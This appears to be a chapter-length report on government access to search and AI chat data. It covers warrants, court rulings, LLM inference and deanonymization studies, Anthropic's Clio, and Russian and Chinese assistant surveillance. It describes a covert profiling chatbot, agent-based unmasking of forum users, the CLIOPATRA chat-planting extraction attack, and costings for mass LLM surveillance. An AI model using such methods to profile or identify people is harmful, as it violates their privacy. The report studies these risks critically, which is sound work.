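The Denver arson case is probably the strongest example. In August 2020 a house fire killed five members of a family who had moved to Colorado from Senegal. Police suspected arson and guessed that the culprits had looked up the address beforehand, so they served Google with a keyword warrant for everyone who had searched for it in the two weeks before the fire. Google objected at first but then complied, and investigators identified five accounts, including one whose user had searched for the address 14 times. Police arrested three teenagers, as Data Privacy and Security Insider's *Controversial Keyword Search Warrant Leads to Arrests in Murder Case* (2023) recounts.

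It is hard to argue that police should have left that crime unsolved, but they also used geofence warrants to investigate stolen pickup trucks and smashed car windows. Google's figures count warrants rather than arrests, so they cannot show how often the method works or how often officers could have found the same person another way.

### Two state courts on keyword warrants

To answer a keyword warrant, Google employees write a text query and run it against billions of search records. The results usually include longer searches that contain the phrase, so a warrant for "123 Main Street" might also return searches for "condos at 123 Main Street". Police first receive the matches without account details and then ask for the identities, sometimes under a second warrant.

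This method works unusually well for a home address, because few people type one that is not their own. The name of a clinic or a protest would match far more people, nearly all with innocent reasons for searching. A reverse prompt warrant for similar words would have the same problem.

One of the Denver defendants, Gavin Seymour, challenged the search. In *The People of the State of Colorado v. Gavin Seymour* (2023), the Colorado Supreme Court agreed that the state constitution protected his search history. It rejected his claim that police had in effect searched Google's whole database, because the search terms filtered out almost everyone. The majority assumed, without deciding, that the warrant was defective because police had no probable cause to suspect any particular person. It still let prosecutors use the evidence, finding that the officers had acted in good faith because no court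 had yet told them that search histories were protected. The judges said they were making "no broad proclamation" about keyword warrants, as quoted in ABA Journal's *Standing by in case of 'dystopian problems'*.

Pennsylvania's *Commonwealth v. Kurtz* (2025) went further in favour of the police. Investigators of a rape and kidnapping had asked Google who searched for the victim's home address within a week of the crime, and the answer led them to the defendant. The lead opinion concluded that an average user has no reasonable expectation of privacy in ordinary internet searches, so it did not decide whether the police had probable cause. It distinguished *Carpenter* on the ground that phone users cannot avoid leaving a location trail, while people who want privacy can avoid searching online by, for example, phoning a restaurant or using library books.

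This is a rather strained account of how people look things up now. If typing something voluntarily is enough to lose constitutional protection, users of AI assistants would lose it too, because a conversation with an assistant is at least as voluntary as a search.

### Does scanning everyone count as searching everyone?

The strongest ruling against geofence warrants came from the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi. In *United States v. Smith* (2024), which is unrelated to the 1979 telephone case, inspectors investigating the robbery of a postal worker obtained an hour of Location History for an area of about 98,000 square metres (24 acres).

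The court held that this was a search even though it covered only an hour, because precise location data can be used to follow someone into their home. It did not accept that users had freely chosen to share the data, because Google had repeatedly asked them to opt in across several apps. It then ruled that the warrant was a general warrant, which names a crime and leaves officers to decide whom to arrest and where to search. The British authorities' use of general warrants was one of the main reasons for the Fourth Amendment.

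The objection applies to the first step of Google's procedure. To find the few phones near the post office, Google had to check all 592 million accounts, while the police had "no idea who they are looking for". A smaller area or a ten-minute window would not solve this problem. The robbers still lost their appeal, because the court found that the inspectors had relied on the warrant in good faith.

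Other judges were more permissive. A Fourth Circuit panel decided the same year that obtaining two hours of location data from an opt-in service was not a search, but the full court threw out that opinion and the Supreme Court rejected its conclusion in *Chatrie* (2026). *Seymour* contains a better defence of reverse searches. If software checks an account without finding a match and no person ever looks at it, the owner has arguably lost very little privacy.

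The central disagreement is whether checking a record and discarding it counts as searching it. The Fifth Circuit's view would rule out even the Denver search. Under the Colorado court's approach, protection against overbroad searches depends on how carefully a judge reads the proposed limits, and judges had signed some very broad warrants.

### Google moves the data

One warrant covered seven areas of Albuquerque, New Mexico, and more than 3,000 people, over a thousand of whom were attending a funeral service at an Islamic centre. The main suspect was not among them because he had never switched on Location History. Another warrant covered 25 square miles around Vail and Aspen in Colorado, including nearly 80 hotels. Google refused to comply with either warrant. Police withdrew the first, and a court cancelled the second.

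These examples come from a brief that Google (2026) filed in the Supreme Court, and the company presumably chose some of the worst. But the brief also gives overall figures. From 2022, Google objected to more than 3,000 geofence warrants as too broad, usually by letter, and in over 2,500 of those cases the police never replied. The government threatened Yahoo with enormous fines when it resisted surveillance in 2008, but many police departments apparently gave up after a single letter from Google. Perhaps they did not need the data very badly, or doubted that the warrants would survive a hearing.

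Courts had blocked individual geofence warrants but had not ended the practice. In December 2023 Google announced that it would store Location History on users' phones instead of on its own servers. It also cut the default storage period from 18 months to three. By July 2025 it had moved or deleted all the old data, and it told the Supreme Court that it "can no longer respond to geofence warrants based on Location History data".

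EFF had pointed out that Microsoft and Garmin collected similar data and had publicly said they would not comply with geofence warrants. That promise depends on each company's willingness to fight the warrants, whereas Google no longer had anything to search.

The change covered only one kind of record at one company. Social media, navigation and gaming apps also collect locations (TLPC, 2025), and phone companies can still produce tower dumps like the one in Durham. Google still stores search histories on its servers, so police can serve keyword warrants like the one in Denver.

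## What language models can infer from conversations, 2023 to 2026

Keyword and geofence warrants, like the NSA's watch lists, rely on exact matches, which are a poor way to learn what people think. A search of stored chats for "protest" would return homework about the Boston Tea Party but miss a user who asks whether it is safe to go downtown on Saturday, because the police took her friend last time.

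An operator can use a language model to search conversations by asking the same question about each one, such as whether the writer plans to attend a demonstration. The model will usually give a sensible answer whatever words or language the writer used, so nobody has to read the chats first or think of the right keyword. It will also answer questions about things the conversation never mentions, such as the writer's age or how they vote. Since 2023, researchers have been measuring how often such answers are right.

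### Guessing from public posts

*Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023), an early experiment, sampled 520 Reddit profiles containing 5,814 comments. The researchers spent about 112 hours reading the comments and recording what they could work out about each person's age, sex, income, location, birthplace, education, occupation and relationship status. They then asked nine language models to make the same guesses. In one of the paper's examples, GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, named Melbourne from a remark about getting stuck at an intersection "waiting for a hook turn", a manoeuvre drivers use there.

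GPT-4's first guess agreed with the researchers' answer 85.5% of the time. It was right about location in 86% of cases, age in 78% and income in 63%. The researchers estimated that the models cost about a hundredth as much as human labellers and worked 240 times faster. The humans could use a search engine and see which forum each comment came from, which the models could not. After commercial anonymisation software had removed every place name it detected, GPT-4 still got about 55% of locations right.

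There were 4,160 attributes to guess, eight for each of 520 people, but the 85.5% covers only the 1,066 that the researchers had been fairly sure of themselves. They had also picked forums where people were likely to reveal personal details, and no Reddit user confirmed the answers. The experiment measured how well a model can replace a human profiler, not how much anyone can learn about a random person.

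Staab and colleagues also simulated a chatbot that made friendly conversation while following a hidden instruction to find out where the user lived and their age and sex. It held 224 conversations with software that played 20 invented users and was told not to reveal these details. The chatbot guessed right 59% of the time. No real people took part, so this is only weak evidence of how well it would work on them.

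### Tests on private chats

Reddit users write for strangers, so private conversations are a better test. Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, analysed the complete ChatGPT histories of 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. They knew each person's age, gender and country. They removed messages in which people described themselves ("as a single mother", for example) and gave the rest to Llama 3.3, a model anyone can download.

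The model's guesses were scored with F1, a measure that runs from 0 to 1 and falls both when the model misses people in a category and when it wrongly puts others there. The model scored 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age, which was divided into four brackets. Always giving the most common answer would have scored 0.26, 0.52 and 0.23. When the model settled on the right country or gender, it usually did so within the first 5% of the history.

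Llama 3.3's mistakes followed stereotypes. It identified only half of the women correctly, because it tended to assume that people asking about software or finance were men. It mistook many Nigerians and Pakistanis with fluent English or technical skills for Americans or Britons, and it put none of the 59 users aged 45 or over in the right age bracket. The best models of 2026 are well ahead of Llama 3.3 and would probably make fewer of these errors.

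Political preference was among the hardest attributes to infer, though it is perhaps what a government trying to stay in power would most like to know. For 212 of the Indian participants, the researchers also had Google and YouTube histories and answers about voting in the 2024 election. Chats gave the best score for voting preference, but it was only 0.52 with three possible answers, compared with 0.46 for Google searches. YouTube searches revealed religion better than chats did (0.83 against 0.71), and Google searches were better than chats for income. A government that already held people's search records would therefore gain some information from their chats, but a limited amount.

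An agency with the full logs would do better than this, because it would have no reason to remove the messages in which people describe themselves. Before filtering, Zaman and Garimella classed 34.5% of 1.24 million messages as containing personal information, and about one message in 200 as revealing political views. The 34.5% is probably too high, because they told the classifier to assume that users were asking about themselves unless they clearly said otherwise. Under that rule, Thelma Arnold's searches about her friends' illnesses would have counted as searches about her own health.

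A language model can occasionally build a detailed profile from one conversation. In the most extreme case in *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (2026), a model correctly inferred 15 of 21 attributes from a single chat.

### Putting names to anonymous accounts

A government doesn't need to infer who wrote most chat logs, because the provider holds the account details. Identification matters more for records separated from an account, such as the copies Google keeps after human review. An agency might also use the chats of named people to try to identify which of them writes an anonymous political blog.

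In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested whether an AI agent could identify users of Hacker News, a technology forum, from their posts. They chose 338 people who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages, so that the agent's answers could be checked. They summarised each person's posts, removed names, links and other direct identifiers, and gave the summary to the agent, which could search the web. The agent identified 226 people correctly and 25 wrongly, and gave no answer for nearly all the rest. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

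The researchers then tested the agent on interviews that an AI system had conducted with scientists about their work, which were closer to assistant conversations. Anthropic had published the interviews with some identifying details removed. Of 33 scientists who had talked about past research, the agent apparently identified nine and got two wrong. The researchers judged the matches by hand and could not fully verify them.

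Web searches are hard to run on millions of people, so Lermen and colleagues also built a procedure for comparing two large sets of accounts. A model extracts clues from each account. Software turns the clues into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are close together for texts with similar meanings, and uses these to find likely matches. A stronger model then compares the best candidates, and the procedure reports a match only if the model's confidence is high enough. When the researchers set the confidence threshold so that 99% of reported matches were right, the procedure linked 45% of Hacker News accounts to the correct LinkedIn profile, compared with 0.1% for an older statistical method. At the same threshold, it matched only 2.8% of Reddit users across different film forums.

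People who link a forum account to their CV make little effort to stay anonymous, so the success rate would presumably be lower for careful dissidents. Most of the tests also assumed the right person was among the candidates. If an agency searches an assistant's logs for a blogger who has never used that assistant, any match is false. Still, at a few dollars per attempt, an agency could try this on people it would never have had a detective spend hours investigating.

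### How Clio summarises millions of chats

Providers already use language models to study their own users in bulk. Anthropic built a system called Clio to learn what people do with Claude without having employees read the conversations. As Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe it, the system works as follows:

1. A small model reads each conversation and answers set questions about it, such as what the user wants done. Its instructions tell it to leave out private details.
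2. Software turns the answers into embeddings and groups conversations with similar ones.
3. The system drops any group with too few conversations or too few separate accounts.
4. A larger model reads a sample of the summaries in each group and writes a title and description, again without private details.
5. Another model checks the descriptions and removes any group whose description still contains something private.
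6. The system arranges the remaining groups in a hierarchy, so that an analyst can start with "writing assistance" and work down to "assistance writing a dark comedy".

In a test on 19,476 artificial conversations with known topics, Clio assigned 94% to the right broad category. An audit of its results from 5,000 real conversations found no private information in its group descriptions.

If an operator ran this on chats about a protest with every protection in place, an analyst might see that several thousand conversations concerned the rights of people under arrest. If the operator deleted the instruction to omit private details, the summaries could mention a student visa, an employer or a friend's name. Without the minimum group size, a group might be a single union branch or a single person. Without the final check, mistakes from the earlier steps would get through. If the operator kept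 an account number next to each summary, the analyst could click on a group and get a list of the people in it. These protections are instructions and settings that whoever runs the system can change.

Anthropic runs a version of Clio with some of its privacy protections switched off. To find people who break its rules, it drops the minimum group sizes and the final check, and it can trace the results to individual accounts. Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?* confirms this and says that only a small number of authorised staff can see the results. Before the 2024 American elections, the company used Claude to pick out conversations about US politics, voting and democratic participation, and then ran Clio on them. Most of the election-related activity it removed was campaign work that its rules prohibited, such as writing campaign material. Anthropic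 was enforcing its published terms, and Tamkin and colleagues report that many of the groups of conversations were harmless, but a government could use much the same method to look for its opponents.

In 2026 Anthropic renamed its Clio system Anthropic Insights and let outside researchers design studies with it (*Enabling independent research on how people use Claude*, 2026). Privacy specialists at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from the published results and failed. Outsiders may still be able to extract private information by planting specially written chats. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) did this in a local copy of Clio and, starting from a person's age, gender and one symptom, extracted the medical history from up to 65% of artificial target conversations. Anthropic considers such an attack impractical against the live system.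 The Imperial audit covered only what an outsider could learn from published results. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) excludes the company's internal use of the tool from its threat model, so the audit does not show what an operator could do, or what a government could make an operator do.

### How much use is personal

AI companies have run the largest studies of what people ask their assistants, using automated classifiers. Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) found in *How People Use ChatGPT* that the share of messages unrelated to work had grown from 53% to more than 70% by July 2025. The study drew on 1.5 million conversations, according to OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT*.

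Much non-work use of ChatGPT is for practical guidance, looking things up and help with writing, rather than intimate conversation. Only 1.9% of messages concerned relationships and personal reflection, and 0.4% involved games or role play, according to the United Nations University summary *What over 2.5 billion daily messages reveal about how people use ChatGPT*. At more than 2.5 billion messages a day, 1.9% is still more than 47 million.

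Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) used a different counting method and reported a higher figure. It started with a million conversations and kept one per user, which left about 639,000. In roughly 6% of these, people wanted advice on what to do in their own lives. Of those conversations, 27% were about health and wellness, 26% careers, 12% relationships and 11% personal finance. Because the sample included only one conversation per user, the share of users who ask for such advice at some point must be higher than 6%.

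Both studies sort conversations by what the user wants, which understates how much people reveal while asking for it. Someone who wants help with a cover letter may paste in ten years of employment history, and the classifier will label the conversation as writing. In Zaman and Garimella's data, jobs and education were the most common kind of personal information, at 25% of the messages they flagged.

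### What it would cost to read everyone's chats

Imagine an agency with the chats of 100 million people, each amounting to a million tokens. A token is a piece of a word, and a million of them come to roughly 750,000 English words. Tamkin and colleagues published a costing for Clio based on Claude 3 Haiku, a small model that cost $0.25 per million tokens of input in 2024. At that price:

- 100 million users × 1 million tokens = 10^14 tokens
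- 10^14 tokens ÷ 1 million × $0.25 = $25 million

This covers only the cost of feeding in the text. Tamkin and colleagues estimated that the whole process, including the summaries and grouping, costs $48.81 for 100,000 conversations of 1,000 tokens each. The imaginary agency has 100 billion conversations of that length, so it would pay about $49 million, or 49 cents a person. A stronger model could easily cost ten times as much, which many governments could still afford.

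Further questions would be cheaper if the agency kept summaries of the conversations. Clio's summaries average about 100 tokens, a tenth of the length of the original conversations. With summaries of that length, searching all 100 million people's records for the answer to a new question would cost around $2.5 million in input costs, as long as the summaries contained the answer.

A human reading 250 words a minute would need 50 hours to read one person's chats. Reading everyone's chats in a year would take about 2.5 million full-time staff, which helps explain why earlier secret police forces had to be selective about whom they watched.

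The $49 million estimate leaves out some of the most difficult parts of surveillance. It assumes that the agency already has the conversations and can read them, but obtaining them might require a warrant, a compliant company or a new law. It also excludes the cost of mistakes and of checking the results. Language models have made it cheap to read conversations, but not to investigate individual cases accurately. If the model flagged just 1% of users, or a million people, spending an hour on each would occupy 500 full-time officers for a year. If the logs came without names, trying to identify everyone at Lermen and colleagues' prices would add between $100 million and $400 million.

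### Where the inferences go wrong

Fiction makes it harder to infer facts about users from their chats. Role play is rare overall but common in the chats that look most intimate. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) found that when people treated ChatGPT as a companion, 43.3% of their conversations were role play and 24.3% were about mental health. A capable model can often tell a character's confession from a user's, at least when it has the whole conversation, but a one-line summary may lose that context. Tamkin and colleagues warn that Clio's summaries can miss sarcasm or include things the user never said. Filters that screen chats for danger also raise false alarms. Anthropic's filters flagged the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters.

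Shared accounts cause a different kind of error, because a family with one subscription looks like a single person with an odd mixture of interests. Police made a similar mistake with Jorge Molina, whose stepfather was using a phone signed in to Molina's Google account. The experiments are little help in measuring this error, because Zaman and Garimella compared each history with one person's details and would have counted a relative's chats as the participant's own.

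The experiments also tested traits with fairly clear answers, such as country or age bracket. Loyalty to a government and willingness to join a protest are vaguer, and none of these studies measured whether a model could predict either one. The Indian voting results suggest caution, since even a choice between three parties or groups of parties was difficult to predict.

A language model may make a judgment about a conversation even when the text contains almost no evidence for it. Anthropic warns in the appendix that Claude will do this if researchers require a judgment about every conversation. In Anthropic's invented example, researchers ask about users' attitudes to running, and Claude treats a request for book recommendations as evidence that someone prefers sitting down. Anthropic advises researchers to include an option such as "nothing notable", and says that badly worded questions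 are hard to catch because nobody can read the underlying chats. An agency could read them, but it would then need the human readers that the software was supposed to replace.

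## Assistants under state control, 2023 to 2026

Some governments can obtain their citizens' conversations much more easily than others. Russian and Chinese companies already have to give the security services records on request, and Russia now requires phone sellers to preinstall a messenger that includes an AI assistant. There is much less evidence of what officials have actually done with this software than of what it could do or what the laws permit.

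### Max becomes hard to avoid

Max is a messaging app made by VK, a state-controlled internet company. Since 1 September 2025, sellers have had to preinstall it on every smartphone and tablet sold in Russia, according to bne IntelliNews' *Russian state Max messenger mandatory across all devices* (2025). At first, shops still sold Apple, Samsung and some other phones without it, according to Meduza's *Russian lawmaker says new mandatory messenger app will not use AI*.

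Blocking competing apps probably mattered more. The authorities blocked Signal in August 2024 and WhatsApp in February 2026, then began blocking Telegram in March, according to *The Max Messenger* (2026), a study by the digital-security lab InterSecLab. Russians increasingly need Max to reach government services, including school enrolment. About 100 million people had registered by early March 2026, and VK said that month that 70 million used it daily, according to the Committee to Protect Journalists' *Russian independent journalists fear MAX app, new online restrictions will hinder reporting*.

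Many users of the Russian messaging app Max are reluctant. *Conspiracy Theories Are Eclipsing the Real Dangers of Russia's Messaging App Max* (Frenkel, 2026) describes fake copies of the app that only display an error screen, so that people can tell their employers it won't start. Even officials reportedly keep Max on a separate phone.

Under the Yarovaya law, communications companies must store what their users send and give it to the security services on request. Accounts of the storage periods differ. Meduza's *Always listening* (2025) gives six months for voice recordings and three months for written messages, while RKS Global's *Исследователи* (2026) gives up to six months for messages and documents and up to three years for metadata. Lawyers quoted by bne IntelliNews said the services can see everything on Max in real time.

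### What the app can do, and to whom

InterSecLab spent nine weeks in the spring of 2026 reading traffic inside VK's messaging app, Max, before the app encrypted it. Max has no end-to-end encryption, which would let only the sender and the recipient read a message, so every message is readable on VK's servers. The servers also transcribe voice messages. During registration, the app uploaded the phone's whole address book, including names and numbers.

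The most unusual finding is that VK can change Max's behavior for a single account without an update or any visible sign to the user. The settings it can change include extra logging, voice transcription and detection of virtual private networks (VPNs), which people use to get around blocked sites. A researcher who finds a feature switched off on a test phone therefore cannot tell whether it is on for a journalist's account.

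InterSecLab collected no evidence that VK or any state body had used these capabilities against a particular person. It also found that one feared component, which can list every app on a phone, never ran in the version it tested.

Frenkel, who leads the technical side of the data team at the independent outlet Mediazona, made a similar point in a commentary for Carnegie Politika. In his view, the real danger is that the authorities can see whatever people write and say inside Max. Some Russians worry that the app tracks their location or spies on their other apps, he wrote, but the state can already get their location from phone masts, and modern phones make spying on other apps very difficult. He was perhaps too relaxed about VPNs. He guessed that Max checked for them to restrict sensitive features such as digital signatures, but InterSecLab found that the app would not send a reply until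 the user turned the VPN off.

Frenkel also states that neural networks filter Max's messages for material of interest to the security services, but he offers no evidence. Anton Nemkin, a member of the Russian parliament's information policy committee, has denied a similar claim. Meduza reported that he called the idea that Max would use AI to write denunciations "pure science fiction" and said there were neither the technical means nor the legal grounds for it. His denial is too broad, because a company that can read every message can also run a language model over them, at a price VK could afford. But nobody has shown that VK or the state does this.

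The documented penalties are more conventional. In late May 2026, a court in Kemerovo, Siberia, fined a woman 30,000 rubles ($404) for sharing a post on Max that it considered disrespectful to President Vladimir Putin. CPJ says this is believed to be the first fine of its kind. The reported facts don't suggest that software searched her private messages. That September, VK added a line to Max's privacy policy allowing it to record how people interact with channels and content, including when they subscribe or unsubscribe, according to The Moscow Times' *«Передает данные ФСБ». Госмессенджер Max начал следить за лайками и комментариями россиян* (2026). Someone looking for the government's opponents might find a list of people who just left a pro-government channel more useful than those people's messages.

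### GigaChat and Alisa depart from the official line

Max came with an assistant, GigaChat, developed by the state-owned bank Sberbank. In summer 2025, while Max was still in testing, a pro-war blogger asked GigaChat for objective, independent Russian-language media. It listed several outlets that Moscow had labelled "foreign agents" or banned as "undesirable", including Meduza. Asked for bloggers to follow, it suggested Alexei Navalny, the opposition leader who had died in prison the year before. Meduza's *'Commitment to providing facts without bias'* reports that GigaChat was recommending state news agencies instead a day after the news site The Bell published its own test.

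The other assistant in Max is Alisa, from the technology company Yandex. In 2026 journalists at Verstka noticed that when users asked about Max's security, Alisa advised them to install Telegram, Signal or WhatsApp. Its answers mentioned that Max lacks end-to-end encryption and that government agencies could obtain users' data with a lawful request. For people who had to use Max, it recommended a separate "maxphone", according to Meduza's *Even the AI assistant inside Russia's state-backed Max messenger*.

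These episodes show that the developers had not managed to make their models follow the official line. A model trained on large amounts of ordinary text picks up ordinary opinions about the government's messenger. Developers can correct an embarrassing answer, as Sberbank apparently did within a day, but only after they find it.

An assistant can give candid advice about surveillance while its operator stores the name of the person who asked, so candid answers are not evidence that the state lacks access to the conversations. For example, someone who asks Alisa in a Max chat how to keep messages from the government sends that question through a system VK can read.

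### The FSB asks for Alisa's data

The clearest known attempt by Russian security services to access an assistant's records involved Alisa in Yandex's smart-home system rather than in Max. Alisa, which Yandex also sells in smart speakers, had more than 64 million users by October 2024, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Russian tech giant fined for refusing to grant FSB round-the-clock access* (2025). The Federal Security Service (FSB) ordered Yandex to give it constant remote access to data from the smart-home system. Yandex refused, and in June 2025 a Moscow judge fined it 10,000 rubles, about $124.

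That was tiny compared with the fines Yahoo had been threatened with in 2008. An industry source told the newspaper Vedomosti that the dispute with Yandex was old, and that paying fines was easier for the company than setting up the access.

It is less certain what the FSB would have received. www1.ru (2025), a minor news site, lists user IDs, registration and login data, and changes to linked phone numbers and email addresses, all of which would be non-content data in American terms. Evgeny Smirnov, a lawyer with the rights group First Department, thought full access could let the FSB listen to users' interactions with the speaker and control other devices at home. Yandex says the speakers send only commands addressed to the assistant, and a 2019 test by the internet-freedom group Roskomsvoboda supported this.

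In 2025 the FSB had the legal power to demand a permanent connection to Yandex's popular assistant but, as far as the court record shows, did not have one. The case concerned permanent access, so it does not show how Yandex answers requests about individual users.

### Fines for looking something up

Since September 2025, deliberately searching for "extremist" material has itself been an offence in Russia, punishable by a fine of 3,000 to 5,000 rubles. The Moscow Times (2025) pointed out that the law does not specify how anyone would monitor searches, and Amnesty International called it vague and too broad. Mediazona's *Searched and about to be fined* (2025) reports that even Margarita Simonyan, the head of the state broadcaster RT, wanted changes to the bill.

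The first person fined was Sergey Glukhikh, a 20-year-old nurse from Kamensk-Uralsky in the Urals. On the morning of 24 September, he searched Google for the Ukrainian "Azov" brigade on the bus to work. FSB officers detained him the same day, copied everything on his phone and released him after two hours. Police charged him in October, and in December a judge fined him 3,000 rubles, about $33. By then he had left his job at the hospital, where his lawyer said people had hounded him.

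Accounts differ on how the FSB learned of Glukhikh's search. His lawyer said his internet provider had reported it. The mobile operator T2 denied providing the information, and an FSB officer told the court that the agency's methods were a state secret. According to the Russian human-rights group OVD-Info (2025), the officer confirmed that Glukhikh had already come to the FSB's attention. This makes it less likely that software picked his search out of everyone else's. The case file contained photographs of the search history on his phone screen, which officers could have taken once they had the phone.

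*Russia* (2026), an essay by the activist Olga Borisova published by Index on Censorship, argues that this is how the law generally works. Typing a forbidden name into Google does not trigger an alert, but police who seize a device and find the search can bring a case. Assistants offer no protection against this, because police holding an unlocked phone with a signed-in chat app can read its whole history without the provider's help or a language model.

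Later cases involved equally minor conduct. Antipov's *Ищете запрещенную музыку через VPN?* (2026) reports that a 19-year-old in Kurgan found and played a banned song through a VPN. On 4 December 2026, the state news agency РИА Новости reported in *Жителя Чечни оштрафовали за поиск экстремистского Telegram-канала* that a court in Chechnya had fined a man in his twenties 3,000 rubles for using his phone's browser to find a banned movement's Telegram channel. He knew about the ban but had looked out of curiosity. According to the same article, only a few uses of the law are known so far.

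If a system were detecting forbidden searches across the whole population, there would have been far more than several cases in fifteen months. Borisova thinks the law's purpose is to frighten people out of searching at all, which would not require many fines.

### The sovereign AI law

Russia has also begun to regulate the models themselves. In July 2026 parliament passed and Putin signed a law creating two categories of large AI model, according to Парламентская газета's *Путин подписал закон о поддержке развития ИИ* (2026). A model counts as "sovereign" only if a Russian company develops it at every stage, including training. A "national" model may include foreign components with an open licence.

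Both kinds must generate their answers and store their data in Russian-owned data centres inside the country, and must pass a check that they comply with Russian law and "traditional spiritual and moral values". The government can decide where organisations may use only these models, though existing systems that already process and store their data in Russia have until September 2032 to comply. The rules for the two categories start on 1 March 2027, and the law contains no new penalties, according to РАПСИ's *Госдума приняла закон о суверенных и национальных моделях ИИ* (2026).

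CNews' *Российские власти передумали запрещать иностранные нейросети* (2026) reports that the Russian government considered banning foreign models but dropped the idea in June. *Sovereign Intelligence*, a hostile analysis by the Ukrainian advocacy group Ukraine Crisis Media Center, calls the law "digital authoritarianism" and concentrates on censorship. The storage rule may matter more for surveillance. None of the reported provisions gives the police a new right to read chats, but their existing powers already let them obtain records that a Russian company keeps in Russia.

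In November 2026 Russia's Interior Ministry warned citizens that personal data in ChatGPT's memory could be used to build a digital dossier and could identify even people who use pseudonyms. *В МВД заявили о риске утечки личных данных при использовании ChatGPT* (Казаков, 2026) reports the ministry's advice to leave real names and addresses out of prompts. This advice is sound and applies equally to GigaChat.

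### China's rules

China's interim measures on public generative AI services took effect in August 2023 and require providers to uphold "core socialist values" in what their models produce. Providers may not collect unnecessary personal information, or unlawfully keep or share prompts that identify a user. But a provider that discovers someone using its service for illegal activity, which in China can include political speech, must keep the records and report the matter to the authorities. Such reports are mostly voluntary in the United States.

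Users cannot easily stay anonymous. A draft of the measures required them to give their real identities. The final text dropped this requirement, but people usually sign up for an assistant with a phone number, and Chinese phone numbers are tied to identity documents. DeepSeek, whose assistant became popular abroad in early 2025, told foreign users that it stored their data on servers in China.

China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to support state intelligence work. Chinese officials point out that it also requires intelligence agencies to respect people's rights. A company can do little to enforce that requirement, because police in China generally approve their own searches and no independent court reviews intelligence requests.

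In December 2025 the internet regulator proposed rules for companion-like assistants, which imitate a human personality and form emotional bonds with users. The draft would require providers to remind people to take a break after two hours, and to bring in a human when someone talks of suicide. To do this, providers would have to assess users' emotional state and dependence. These are reasonable protections for lonely or suicidal people, but they would also legally require providers to monitor the most intimate conversations people have with assistants.

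### Plans for monitoring tools

Some of the most specific evidence about Chinese ambitions comes from OpenAI, which has found users in China although it does not offer ChatGPT there. In February 2025 it said it had banned accounts that used ChatGPT to debug code and write sales pitches for a tool that would search Western social media for calls to protest about human rights in China. The tool appeared to run on another company's model. In October 2025 OpenAI described an account, apparently linked to a Chinese government entity, whose user asked for help with a proposal to compare the travel bookings of Uyghurs and other "high-risk" people with police records. Another user asked for promotional material for a social media "probe" that would look for political, ethnic and religious content.

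These are requests for help with documents and code. OpenAI could not confirm that anyone had used the tools, and people who write sales pitches tend to exaggerate. The users were presumably the careless ones, since a Chinese official with a domestic model has no need to describe a surveillance project to an American company. OpenAI found them because it could read their conversations and link those conversations to accounts, which is the same access people fear a government might have.

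In March 2025 TechCrunch reported similar evidence from outside OpenAI. An exposed database held about 133,000 examples meant to teach a language model to flag sensitive material, including complaints about corrupt police and rural poverty. Its owner was unknown, but the examples show that somebody was building a system to recognise complaints by their meaning. The examples came from public content, however, and neither the database nor OpenAI's reports show Chinese police searching users' stored chats with an assistant.

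### Public-service chatbots in democracies

A democratic government that runs its own chatbot for benefits or visas also holds the chat logs, so it doesn't have to request them from a company. People can usually phone or use a commercial assistant instead, whereas Russia has been taking that kind of choice away from users of messaging apps. Legal protection can still be weaker than people might expect in a democracy. In the United States, the Privacy Act of 1974 restricts what one agency may pass to another, but it lets an agency answer a written request from law enforcement without a judge's approval. It also generally protects only citizens and permanent residents, so it probably wouldn't cover a student who asked an official chatbot whether she could lose her visa over an arrest.

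## Government demands for AI conversations, 2024 to 2026

American investigators usually have to get a person's chats from the company that stores them or from the person's own devices. OpenAI and Anthropic publish counts of the government requests they receive, and reporters have found some of the underlying cases in court records. Nearly all of these cases began with a suspect whose name the police already knew. The main exception is a warrant from Maine.

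### The Maine warrant

Agents of the US agency Homeland Security Investigations (HSI) had been trying since 2019 to identify a man who helped run child-abuse sites on the dark web. There were at least 15 sites with at least 300,000 users, according to heise online's *Precedent*. The man told an undercover agent on one of the sites that he used ChatGPT, and shared some of his prompts and the replies. He had asked "what would happen if sherlock holmes met q from star trek?" and had received part of a humorous poem, in the style of Donald Trump, about Trump's love of the song "Y.M.C.A."

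In September 2025 federal prosecutors obtained a warrant that identified a ChatGPT user by two prompts and the replies to them, without giving a name. Neither exchange had anything to do with the crimes, but both were useful to HSI because OpenAI probably had the same text stored under somebody's account. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* (2026), the warrant dated the Sherlock Holmes prompt to about 18 April 2025. It required OpenAI to supply any information for April 2025 that would identify the user, including names on the account, login details, network addresses and a record of sessions.

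The warrant became public in October 2025, when Brewster (2025) reported on the newly unsealed records in *DHS Ordered OpenAI To Share User Data In First Known Warrant*. According to Brewster, HSI had also sought payment data and details of the user's other ChatGPT conversations. OpenAI sent back an Excel spreadsheet, but its contents are not public.

HSI apparently did not need the spreadsheet to identify the suspect. He had told the undercover agent that he had lived in Germany for seven years, that his father had served in Afghanistan and that the military would not hire him because he was too overweight. Military recruiters knew of an applicant who matched that description, according to Gizmodo's *DHS Asks OpenAI to Unmask User Behind ChatGPT Prompts*, and prosecutors charged a 36-year-old man who had worked at an American air base in Germany. Gizmodo also reported that HSI had not asked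 OpenAI for identifying information because it believed it already knew who he was, but the terms of the warrant show that it did ask.

### Why it was narrow, and why that may not last

The ChatGPT warrant is the first known reverse prompt warrant. In *Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant*, Pfefferkorn judged it properly limited because it sought one user and the agents had shown probable cause to link that user to the sites. By contrast, a keyword warrant for searches of a street address can identify party guests and pizza delivery drivers as well as an arsonist.

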